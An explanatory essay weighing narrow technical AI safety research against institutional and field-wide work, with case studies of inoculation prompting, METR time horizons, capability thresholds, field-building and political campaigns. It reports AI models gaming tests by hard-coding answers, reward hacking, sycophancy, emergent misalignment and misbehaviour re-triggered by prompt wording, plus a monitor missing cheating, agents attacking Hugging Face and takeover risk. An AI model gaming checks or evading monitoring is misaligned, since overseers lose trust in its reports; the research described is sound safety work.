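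2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces much of that labour and thought, people will have less influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
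5. Problems in one system make the others worse. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence laws and then use those laws to become wealthier.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will no longer be able to obtain resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The second step is easy to overlook because every large society so far has needed its people. A government that lives on income tax has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. A government with human soldiers also has to consider whether they would obey an order to fire on a crowd. Once AI companies pay nearly all the tax and machines do the policing, the government might still treat people well, but it would no longer need to.

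Aligning each AI separately doesn't prevent most people from losing power. For example, a supermarket chain might replace its buyers and managers with an AI that does exactly what the owners want. The chain's costs fall, and its competitors have to replace their staff too or lose customers. Former staff have less to spend, so businesses do less to serve them. Political parties use obedient AIs to find policies that please the companies with money to donate. Most people end up with less power, even though each AI follows its instructions and each owner makes a sensible decision. Better alignment could even speed this up, because owners will hand over more work to an AI they trust.

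Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures against gradual disempowerment but regard most as stopgaps, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. It concludes that much of the work would have to happen after the AI exists, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people can still meet their needs.

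Others doubt that people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, when people also notice what a technology is doing to them, organise against it and sometimes change its course. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can choose to go through or not.

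This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but people's ability to resist may depend on when they do it. A strike can stop a factory only if the factory needs workers, so people may be least able to resist when they have the most reason to. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict. Customers can similarly ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money because they expect it to fail.

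### Thinking about politics

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the field needs to get better at questions like these. In a talk in Boston, he said that effective altruism and AI safety had moved from developing ideas to building organisations, and then to influencing the world on a large scale. If a start-up fails, its founders can close it with little harm, but a mistake in AI regulation could affect everyone. He therefore wants more "sociopolitical thinking", meaning historically informed attempts to understand the forces that shape societies.

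He used the environmental movement as a warning, claiming that it had helped cause climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he told his audience to take such claims only about 80% as strongly as he put them. He could imagine AI safety making similar mistakes, such as centralising control of AI to make it safer and so making it easier for an AI to take over.

Ngo also described a conflict within the field. Some people mainly fear anarchy, in which anyone with a language model could make a biological weapon, so they want central control. Others mainly fear that a few companies, officials or AIs will gain too much power, so they want to spread control more widely. Each group's remedy can make the other group's problem worse. Ngo would like rules with strong checks and balances, as in a constitution, but says he doesn't have great solutions. Narrow research can test whether a model helps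 people make biological weapons, but it can't settle who should control that model.

Ngo's talk also showed how easily this kind of thinking can go wrong. He said that the American economy had grown twice as fast as Europe's over about 20 years, basically because of regulation. A reader pointed out that population growth explained most of the gap on his graph, which showed growth of 55% in America and 35% in Europe between 2000 and 2022. The American population had grown by about 20% and the EU's by about 5%. With the EU's population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.2 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), almost the same as Europe's. Other readers cited figures that did show a widening gap in productivity, and the first reader found that sources disagreed about the past.

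Ngo had said he was well outside his expertise and invited corrections. Still, a policy based on the original graph could have been wrong for years before anyone noticed. When Ruth makes an equally bad error, she has a good chance of finding it by repeating her experiment.

### Insufficient work can still be the best next step

Many technical researchers already accept that technical work alone is not enough to make AI safe. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) set out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It left out policy research, but said technical solutions were "necessary but not sufficient" for the safety of AI as a whole.

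This doesn't show whether the next person should do technical or institutional work. That depends on how quickly each can improve as well as on which is weaker, as with Xu's two parts that both have to work. Suppose aligned AI has a 50% chance and sound institutions, independently, have a 20% chance. If a year of technical work adds 0.1 percentage points to the first and a year of institutional work adds 0.02 percentage points to the second, the technical year raises the chance of getting both by twice as much, even though institutions are the weaker part.

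Stephen Casper, who helped write the Singapore Consensus, thinks the field has the balance wrong. He says alignment is sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe results from systemic effects and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have virtually solved the technical problem. Power stations reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the world remains in danger because of its institutions.

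The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied with a comparison from biology. He wrote that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies potential pandemic viruses without adequate precautions, but that the people who invented the strictest kind of laboratory didn't waste their time. In his view, some people should make such laboratories cheap and easy to use, while others persuade scientists to use them or campaign against the most dangerous experiments.

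Casper agrees that good laboratories and alignment methods are worth having. But he argues that AI companies and their allies focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies, and that progress on it can hasten powerful AI and make misuse more harmful. He also thinks it more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment, whereas Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align. So they disagree largely about how much alignment work remains, and we can't settle that by arguing that safety is a property of a whole system.

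Another reader doubted that today's institutional problems would last. The reader argued that smarter people or AIs could solve most failures to cooperate, so the ones that worry Casper will be obsolete within a few decades. On this view, the important question is whether the AIs or enhanced humans who take over the decisions want what people want, and much of that question is technical. But the people who profit from an arrangement may not ask their AIs to change it, however clever the AIs are.

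### What can one person move?

Someone can be right about a systemic risk without knowing how to reduce it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that gradual disempowerment is a major part of the problem, but says he knows of no good proposed solution. People who are convinced by the argument may therefore have nothing useful to do about it. They might achieve more by working on a narrower problem, just as a resident who correctly blames a city's traffic problems on sixty years of bad planning might achieve more by getting one dangerous junction fixed.

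Some systemic plans are especially hard because they require a whole industry to change direction. Greenblatt, who thinks today's methods may carry over to more advanced AI, is sceptical of attempts to move developers from the current kind of AI to a fundamentally safer one. He thinks it would be very hard to make the alternative competitive enough.

Another writer sees the same weakness in plans to replace other harmful technologies. People developed plastic billiard balls partly to save elephants, but he thinks they replaced ivory mainly because they were much cheaper. He thinks reducing the harm, adding safeguards, or regulating or banning the technology usually achieves more.

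A critic replied that solar and wind power showed steering could work, and that renewables had reached about 40% of energy production in the European Union. The sceptic answered that this figure was for electricity, and that solar supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. Even if solar did replace fossil fuels, he wanted evidence that deliberate policy was responsible rather than ordinary progress and market forces. Neither could show how quickly solar would have improved without the policies.

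These doubts apply to replacing one technology with another, not to systemic work in general, since the sceptic himself recommends regulation as an alternative.

### Reports, courts, auditors and habits

People who favour systemic work can answer that it doesn't require redesigning society all at once. Casper's priorities are to make governments more capable of dealing with AI, to increase transparency and accountability, and to prepare for disasters. Some measures that serve these aims are small enough for one person to work on.

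*Incident reporting* would help people find problems that no single company can see. If a strange failure happens once at each of eight companies, all eight may dismiss it as bad luck. Someone who reads all the reports has a better chance of seeing a pattern. Companies may worry that reporting will help a competitor or embarrass them, but Song and colleagues point out that Boeing and Airbus already cooperate on safety information. A single researcher could draft a standard form, or work out which near misses companies should report.

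*Liability* makes companies pay for harm they do to others. Suppose a $1 million precaution reduces the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, preventing $5 million of expected harm. A company that never has to pay for accidents would lose money by taking the precaution, but liability for the full amount makes it worth the cost. However, a company worth $50 million can't pay more than that, so it would expect to save only $500,000 and might skip the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit also wouldn't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that leaves no working courts, and it is hard to sue anyone for gradual disempowerment.

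Dobbe argues that developers can often foresee faults that ordinary users can't, and so should be responsible for preventing the harm. Otherwise users may end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented.

*Audits* let outsiders check what a company says about its AI. Song and colleagues want research on how to give auditors thorough access without letting anyone steal the model, which is a narrow technical problem. But auditors who checked only whether each part of Mars Polar Lander met its requirements could have approved the lander. To avoid a similar mistake, AI auditors would have to look beyond the model and find out who can stop a release, what happens to warnings, and which other systems the model can affect.

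*Safety culture* is harder to change by decree. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend starting with clear, interesting research problems and funding to work on them, because they think top AI researchers respond badly to complaints from people who have contributed little. On this view, Tom might get further with a good experiment than with another essay about the field's priorities. He could put agents from several companies into a simulated market and publish a test that shows when they start to cause harm together. That would be a narrow project about a structural risk, and other researchers could use it even if they disagreed with him about the rest of the field.

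## What have narrow and field-wide efforts achieved so far?

People have tried both narrow and systemic strategies on real problems, and some of the results are now old enough to judge. Six of the best-known efforts are a training technique, a measure of AI progress, a proposal for company policies, the growth of the field itself, a series of public statements, and a campaign aimed at legislators. To judge each one, it helps to know how much effort it took, who took up the result, and whether the same thing would have happened without it.

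### Inoculation prompting

Ruth's technique is real, and two groups published papers on it on the same day in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried it on a toy problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. Then they repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, and left the sentence out when they tested the model. The model now answered in English but still often used capitals.

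In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour for three different training datasets, including one whose only fault was odd tastes in art and music.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model could still learn useful skills this way. They trained a small model on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a test. When the training prompts asked for cheating, the finished model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained without the request. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before training, although every example it had learned from was a cheat. But the technique was sensitive to small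 changes in wording. On a different task, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) gives clearer numbers for newer and larger models. It tests a version of the technique that also mixes some clean examples into the training data, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement.

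| Fault | Model | No inoculation | With inoculation | With inoculation, when a user types the training prompt or something close to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers | Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Hard-coding answers | OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | Qwen | 29.8% | 17.7% | 50.3% |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | OLMo | 14.9% | 14.7% | 32.9% |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | Qwen | 24.7 | 18.2 | 25.4 |
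| Harassment (score out of 100) | OLMo | 8.8 | 20.3 | 26.4 |

The effect on hard-coding is very large, but the effect on agreeing with wrong answers is modest in one model and almost zero in the other, and OLMo's harassment got worse. The last column shows that the fault is still in the model and that a user can bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless instructions could bring it back if their form was similar to the training prompt's, including some with the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own answers, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

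Inoculation prompting took few resources to develop. The two original papers had 18 authors between them, and much of the work consisted of training small models or paying to train one through OpenAI's public service. Anthropic took it up within months. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had used the technique in its "highest-risk settings", along with other measures against reward hacking (getting a high score in training by cheating). Although it had greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning, it saw no significant rise in such behaviour compared with earlier models, apart from some over-eagerness when the model operated a computer. For its later model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the technique as a backup to its checks on training tasks and data, and said it had mitigated but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking.

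Anthropic, a commercial developer, has used inoculation prompting in at least two models. Nobody outside the company can tell how much difference it made, because Anthropic used several measures at once. The technique also had an unexpected drawback. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on known examples of cheating, the monitoring missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that kind of cheating as permissible.

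There is unusually good evidence that someone else would have found the technique. According to *Inoculation prompting* (2025), a post that announced both papers, the two groups learned that they were studying the same idea too late to merge their work, so they agreed on a name and a release date. A third group was trying a related method in reinforcement learning at about the same time. An earlier paper on emergent misalignment had shown that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts asked for the code for educational purposes. Two of Wichers's co-authors were Anthropic employees, so the company was involved with the idea from the start. If either group had given up, the technique would probably have appeared within weeks or months anyway.

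The researchers had also hoped that a single general instruction might protect a model throughout its training. In the discussion under the post, one of them recalled the theory behind this hope, that a model told to cheat is only following instructions. The researcher now thinks the prompt works mainly by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so that training doesn't push it further in that direction. If so, people need to know about each fault beforehand and write a specific prompt for it.

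### METR's time horizon

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In March 2025 it published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, which measures a model by the length of the tasks it can finish. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them, which took more than 2,500 hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

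P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. In the original paper, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

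Forecasters, a government body and a company have all used the measure, so people who disagree about much else in AI can debate the same trend. The forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The UK's AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), based on the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic gave about four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

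Ngo had already suggested in 2023 that people describe an AI by how long human experts would need to match it. METR did the tedious work of finding the experts, paying them and timing them. A company could easily afford this, but it would have less reason to publish bad results for its own models, and outsiders would have less reason to believe good ones. So without METR, a comparable public measure might have taken much longer to appear, though this is an untested judgement about incentives.

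The measure is also becoming less useful. METR said in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that length. It is also much easier to find people who quote the time horizon than decisions it changed. The graph might lead a minister to hire more safety researchers, but it might also lead an investor to buy shares in a company that trains larger models.

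### Capability thresholds

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies write down in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for their existing safeguards. The companies would test for those abilities as they built larger models. If a model had one, the company would have to improve its safeguards or pause.

The idea spread quickly. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in the same month, thanked ARC Evals for its help, and said the group's framework had inspired it. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess whether a model has reached such a threshold. This is close to the sequence Karnofsky imagined, in which a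 weak voluntary standard gradually becomes law.

The policies also changed what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Another threshold concerns AIs that can do AI research. To practice for models that would cross it, Anthropic (2025) wrote a trial report on the risk of Opus 4 sabotaging people's work and invited METR to review it. Anthropic, quoted by NDTV, said it promised such reports for future models because it knew they would come close to the threshold. METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6.

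These reports contain information that a company would not normally advertise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists some of the problems disclosed in the August 2026 edition. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one instance agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without monitoring or restrictions.

Anthropic removed the most demanding part of its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version kept the risk reports, which take some staff time and cause some embarrassment, whereas a pause could make a company lose the race. The change therefore fits the argument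 that companies drift back to the level of safety effort that suits them.

Anthropic's acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than most campaigns have. But the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The companies would probably have published something without ARC Evals, though they might have left out the thresholds.

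The proposal was a small project by a small organisation, but it was aimed at every developer of advanced AI, and one could check whether a company had adopted it. Supporters of both approaches can cite it, for the small effort it required in the case of narrow work and for its effects in the case of systemic work.

### The growth of the field

The most obvious success of field-wide efforts is the growth of the field itself. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025, roughly a thirtyfold increase, or about 53% a year.

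Some of this would have happened anyway. ChatGPT came out in the middle of the period and interested millions of people in AI. 80,000 Hours accepts this but thinks the field would be much smaller without deliberate efforts to recruit and train people. Its main evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path.

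The survey shows that people remember these projects as important, but not what they would have done without them. Someone already determined to work on AI safety would probably have taken a course if one existed and remembered it fondly. The survey also left out everyone who took the same course and went into other fields. Coefficient Giving funds this kind of project, so it was partly evaluating its own work.

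BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses with a staff of seven, has the most impressive figures. It has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. That is close to the size of the whole field in 2025, so the two counts probably use different dates or definitions of an AI safety job. 80,000 Hours suggests that if the courses made each of those 1,000 people only 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

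The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends entirely on it:

| Increase in each person's chance of joining | Extra careers | Extra careers per current member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 3% | 30 | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 |

BlueDot's record looks good even at 3%. At 1%, each staff member would have produced 1.4 careers over several years, so they might have done about as much by taking research jobs themselves.

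Adding a person to the field also doesn't necessarily add a full person's worth of work. If a vacancy already has 300 applicants, a newcomer who gets the job adds only the difference between their work and that of the person who would otherwise have been hired. 80,000 Hours thinks this difference is often large, since few applicants have what employers want. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. The research fellows alone would exceed the guide's count of everyone in the field a year earlier, and they can't all find research jobs unless employers create many more.

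However, training programmes have clearly contributed to some useful research. Anthropic says that Wichers and colleagues did their work on inoculation prompting in its Fellows Program, and some of them came from another programme, MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. The technique was discovered twice, and without field-building there might have been fewer people to discover it.

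In its guide, 80,000 Hours reports that some people think the field's impact so far has been mostly negative, for example because it drew attention to how valuable AI could be or made AI safety look like a left-wing cause. It also warns that recruiters may send people into useless work or put off the most capable people, and says it has seen both happen, though much less often than the good outcomes. It acknowledges that people who never joined are hard to survey.

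### Public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a small research organisation, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

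The shorter statement asked for nothing in particular, which is probably one reason those people could sign it. It has still been useful. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised a campaign for the British group ControlAI, says he shares it more often than any other evidence when he explains the subject to legislators. It lets him show them that the people building AI have called AI a possible threat to human survival. He adds that the statement is getting old, and that some signatories have been less explicit since then.

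Governments also started to act in 2023. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November and set up the organisation that became the AI Security Institute. But the British prime minister was already interested in AI risk before the statement came out, having met the heads of the same three companies about it a few days earlier. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 could explain the letter, the statement and the summit equally well.

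The 2026 statements have a similar problem. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

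By the end of that month, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed an accord at the White House (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had rejected the idea that AI needed guardrails.

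Amodei's essay may have contributed to the accord, which came 17 days later and also involved outsiders checking on companies. But the companies were also dealing with the aftermath of a serious attack, official investigations and pressure from legislators, and a company that expects binding rules has a good reason to sign a promise that nobody can enforce. The companies ignored the specific, demanding request in the March 2023 letter, and the accord they signed commits them to much less. It is unclear whether the accord gives them a shared way to slow down or only makes them more comfortable continuing.

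### ControlAI's direct approach

ControlAI tries to get legislators to support binding rules against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It first gets a politician's attention, usually with an unsolicited email. It then explains the risk in a meeting, persuades the politician to care, and asks for some action. Alfour says that persuading legislators to care takes almost no work, because they don't want to die either. Most of the legislators his colleagues meet have never heard of the risk.

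In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. If all 112 had been briefed, up to three-quarters of the briefings led to a signature. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium. He says policy experts had warned him that politicians wouldn't be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and advised him to discuss current issues instead.

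These figures are evidence against the experts' warning, since a politician who thought the subject was absurd would not have signed. They are not a measure of whether the campaign has reduced any risk, which one critic examined in a reply to the essay. The critic counted only 35 of the 112 signatories in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The others were in the House of Lords, which has much less power, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. Another motion had 33 MPs' signatures in early February, which suggested to the critic that a fair number of MPs simply dislike AI and will sign statements saying so.

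The critic then searched for what five of the 35 MPs had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for alarming behaviour, so both narrow research and ControlAI contributed to it.

Another commenter distinguished real political actions from fake ones, arguing that an MP can sign a vague statement after one meeting, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money needs votes from people who are convinced. Alfour replied that he wants to build a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. That plan is reasonable, and it can be judged by whether the harder actions follow. The head of CeSIA, a French group that does similar work, found the 112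 signatures impressive, and another reader who had thought the approach was a long shot now thought it more likely to work.

Alfour gives no figures for ControlAI's staff or spending. One reader asked how much effort each signature took, and whether a team ten times as large could get 350 MPs, a majority, to sign. If ControlAI approached the most sympathetic MPs first, each further signature will take more effort than the last.

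In most of the essay, Alfour attacks more cautious groups. He thinks that people in AI safety keep finding reasons not to tell the public and politicians plainly about extinction. Programmers join the safety teams of AI companies or work on evaluations, policy experts join think tanks that rarely mention extinction to policymakers, and donors pay for all of it. He thinks each choice is defensible but that together they are too convenient to be a coincidence. He calls the force behind them "the Spectre" and says that because of it, the public and politicians heard about the danger ten years too late.

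Alfour has a point about honesty. If an organisation's staff believe that AI might kill everyone and leave this out when they advise a government, the government is missing something it would want to know. Alfour thinks they should mention it even if silence would be better tactics. His critics in the discussion mostly answered a different claim, about which kind of work is more effective.

His evidence on effectiveness is much weaker. ControlAI's signatures can't show that its approach is better, because they don't measure what evaluators or think tanks have achieved. He also suggests that readers who want to object that signing a statement isn't regulation should ask themselves why that was their first thought. Someone could defend even a useless campaign this way. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he raises money for ControlAI and describes the Spectre as a repeated obstacle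 to doing so.

### Six successes and an unknown number of failures

These cases are on the list because people have heard of them, and people are more likely to hear about projects that succeed. The cases are therefore a poor guide to what a typical project achieves.

Suppose 200 narrow projects each take one person a year and have a 2% chance of changing what a large company does. Suppose also that ten campaigns each take 20 person-years and have a 20% chance of changing a law. Both groups use 200 person-years. On average, the narrow projects produce four successes and the campaigns two.

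In this example, a campaign is ten times as likely to succeed as a narrow project, but there are twice as many narrow successes. Someone who collects only success stories may therefore conclude that narrow work is more reliable. A campaigner who cites only the success rates leaves out that each campaign costs 20 times as much. Comparing the two strategies also requires knowing whether a changed law is worth more than twice as much as a changed company practice. The six real cases don't even show how many narrow projects and campaigns were attempted.

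Credit is also difficult to divide. Suppose a technique would not exist without a certain researcher, and the researcher would not have entered the field without a certain course. The researcher and the course each have a counterfactual impact equal to the whole technique, so a funder that adds the two together will count it twice. Giving all the credit to either one would also be wrong. Double counting is probably common, because narrow and field-wide efforts rely on each other so much. ControlAI uses the 2023 statement, an MP it recruited uses Apollo's experiments, and training programmes supplied some of the people behind inoculation prompting.

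Judgments of these efforts can also change over time. In 2024, someone could have described capability thresholds as a small proposal that got leading companies to say they would stop if their models became too dangerous. By March 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn the most important part. If a serious accident leads legislators to turn the thresholds into strict law, the proposal may look better than it ever did.

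None of the six efforts has a measured effect on the chance of a catastrophe. Inoculation prompting comes closest, because researchers can count how often a model cheats with and without it, but they can only guess whether less cheating means less danger. Capability thresholds led to stricter safeguards for at least one model and became part of a state law, but nobody knows how much the safeguards or the law reduced the danger. For the other four, the evidence covers only what people said, signed, published or chose as a career.

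### What happens when the work fails

Failures of narrow projects are easier to find, because researchers often report them alongside their successes. Wichers and colleagues list prompts that didn't work. Africa and Holmes show that their improved method fails on sycophancy and harassment. Wen and colleagues report that an idea their agents found made no clear difference to a production model. There must also be many projects that failed completely, but nobody has counted them, and they are less visible because a researcher who gets no result after six months often moves on without writing anything.

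Some field-wide failures are very public. The companies did not pause in 2023, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Both campaigns may still have done some good by starting an argument, so it is hard to call them failures with much confidence. It also means the people who ran them can always claim to have raised awareness and never have to admit that they achieved nothing. ControlAI is more candid than most about this. It began with short campaigns around the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, then started a longer one on superintelligence and extinction. Before it settled on briefing legislators, it ran the longer campaign by what Alfour calls traditional methods. He says the results were unclear and it was hard to know how much ControlAI had contributed to anything.

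The unnoticed failures may be more serious. If a clumsy introduction puts off a brilliant student, or a bad meeting convinces a minister that people who worry about AI are cranks, the people responsible may never find out. Ruth usually loses a year when her experiment fails, but a failed field-wide effort can make the next person's job harder. A critic in the discussion of Alfour's essay accused ControlAI of this kind of damage, saying its deepfake campaign had exaggerated the problem and misled the public. Alfour denied it.

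Narrow work can also do hidden damage. Developers may trust a model because it passes the usual tests, even though certain words in a prompt can still trigger the misbehaviour, as Dubiński and colleagues showed. A company may then release a model that it would otherwise have held back. There is no good evidence that narrow failures are harmless, but they tend to leave data that others can often use to find the mistake, as happened with inoculation prompting within about six months.

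Some field-wide efforts could collect better evidence fairly easily. A training programme that accepts 50 people could compare the careers of applicants it ranked 41st to 50th with the careers of those it ranked 51st to 60th. The two groups would be about equally promising, so the programme would probably account for most of any large difference between them. ControlAI could pick 200 MPs it hasn't yet approached and try to brief a random 100 of them first. A year later, it could compare what the two groups had said and how they had voted.

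## How should expected impact be weighed against uncertainty?

Nobody can measure how much a year of safety work reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so comparing Ruth's year with Tom's requires an estimate. A few people have tried to make such estimates for whole careers. In a table published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, one writer gave alignment researchers as a group a 10% chance of averting an AI disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided this by the number of researchers.

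A commenter objected that this estimate gives the average impact of a researcher, while someone choosing a career needs to know the marginal impact. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting the disaster, 500 would probably have much more than a 5% chance, so the second 500 add less than the first. The writer accepted the point and added a correction.

### What one more person adds

Suppose 1,000 people together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the field reduces the risk by the same amount. Growing from one person to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so each doubling reduces the risk by about one point. Adding one more person to the 1,000 is about a 700th of a doubling, so that person reduces the risk by roughly 0.0014 points, or a seventh of the average.

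If n people reduce the risk by k ln n, the average reduction per person is (k ln n) / n, and the next person adds about k / n. The next person therefore adds about 1 / ln n times the average. When n is 1,000, ln n is about 6.9, so the next person adds about one-seventh of the average.

The answer changes if the field had to reach a certain size before it achieved anything. If the first 100 people had no effect, the 10 points come from only 3.3 doublings, and one more person adds a little under half the average contribution per person. Near the bottom of the logistic curve, an extra person may add more than the average so far.

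*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) also divides a total by the number of researchers. It estimates that each researcher saves 5 million years of life under moderate assumptions and 830 under cautious ones. Correcting for logarithmic returns would reduce both figures by a factor of eight or nine, which matters little because they differ by a factor of 6,000.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, posted in April 2026, assumes that every doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk. That figure comes from a forum comment, and the writer, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who used Claude for much of the calculation, admits that nobody has measured it. The other assumptions were meant to be modest, including a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and less than four working years before advanced AI ends the career. The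 student still concluded that joining the field does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which can save a life for roughly $4,000.

A month later, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group had never given the 0.75% estimate the student attributed to it. Its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student couldn't remember where 0.75% came from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using the group's real figure would raise the result from $5.1 million to about $170 million, with everything else unchanged. A calculation this sensitive can't show whether Ruth's project is slightly better than Tom's, though it can still show that a career is worth considering.

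### A likely small gain or an unlikely large one

Suppose Ruth's project has a 30% chance of reducing the risk of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is a reduction of 0.003 points. Tom's campaign has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by one point and a 0.5% chance of raising it by one point, perhaps by turning an important politician against AI safety. Its expected reduction is 0.01 − 0.005, or 0.005 points, so Tom seems to have the better plan.

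| Chance that Tom's campaign backfires | Expected reduction from Tom's campaign | Expected reduction from Ruth's project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 points | 0.003 points |
| 0.5% | 0.005 points | 0.003 points |
| 0.7% | 0.003 points | 0.003 points |
| 1% | 0 | 0.003 points |
| 1.5% | −0.005 points | 0.003 points |

Ruth's project is better if the chance of backfire is above 0.7%, but nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to distinguish 0.7% from 0.5%. Nobody has records of 1,000 similar campaigns, and even those wouldn't be enough. A 0.5% chance would produce about five backfires and a 0.7% chance about seven, and luck could easily account for the difference.

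Ruth's numbers are no more certain than Tom's. If her chance of success is 60% instead of 30%, her project's expected value exceeds Tom's original figure. If her chance of success is 30% but there is also a 30% chance that her technique gives a company false confidence and raises the risk by 0.01 points, her project's expected value is zero.

### Hits-based giving

One approach is to choose the option with the higher expected value despite the uncertainty. A rough estimate may be the best guide available, and people who refuse to make one still have to choose what to work on.

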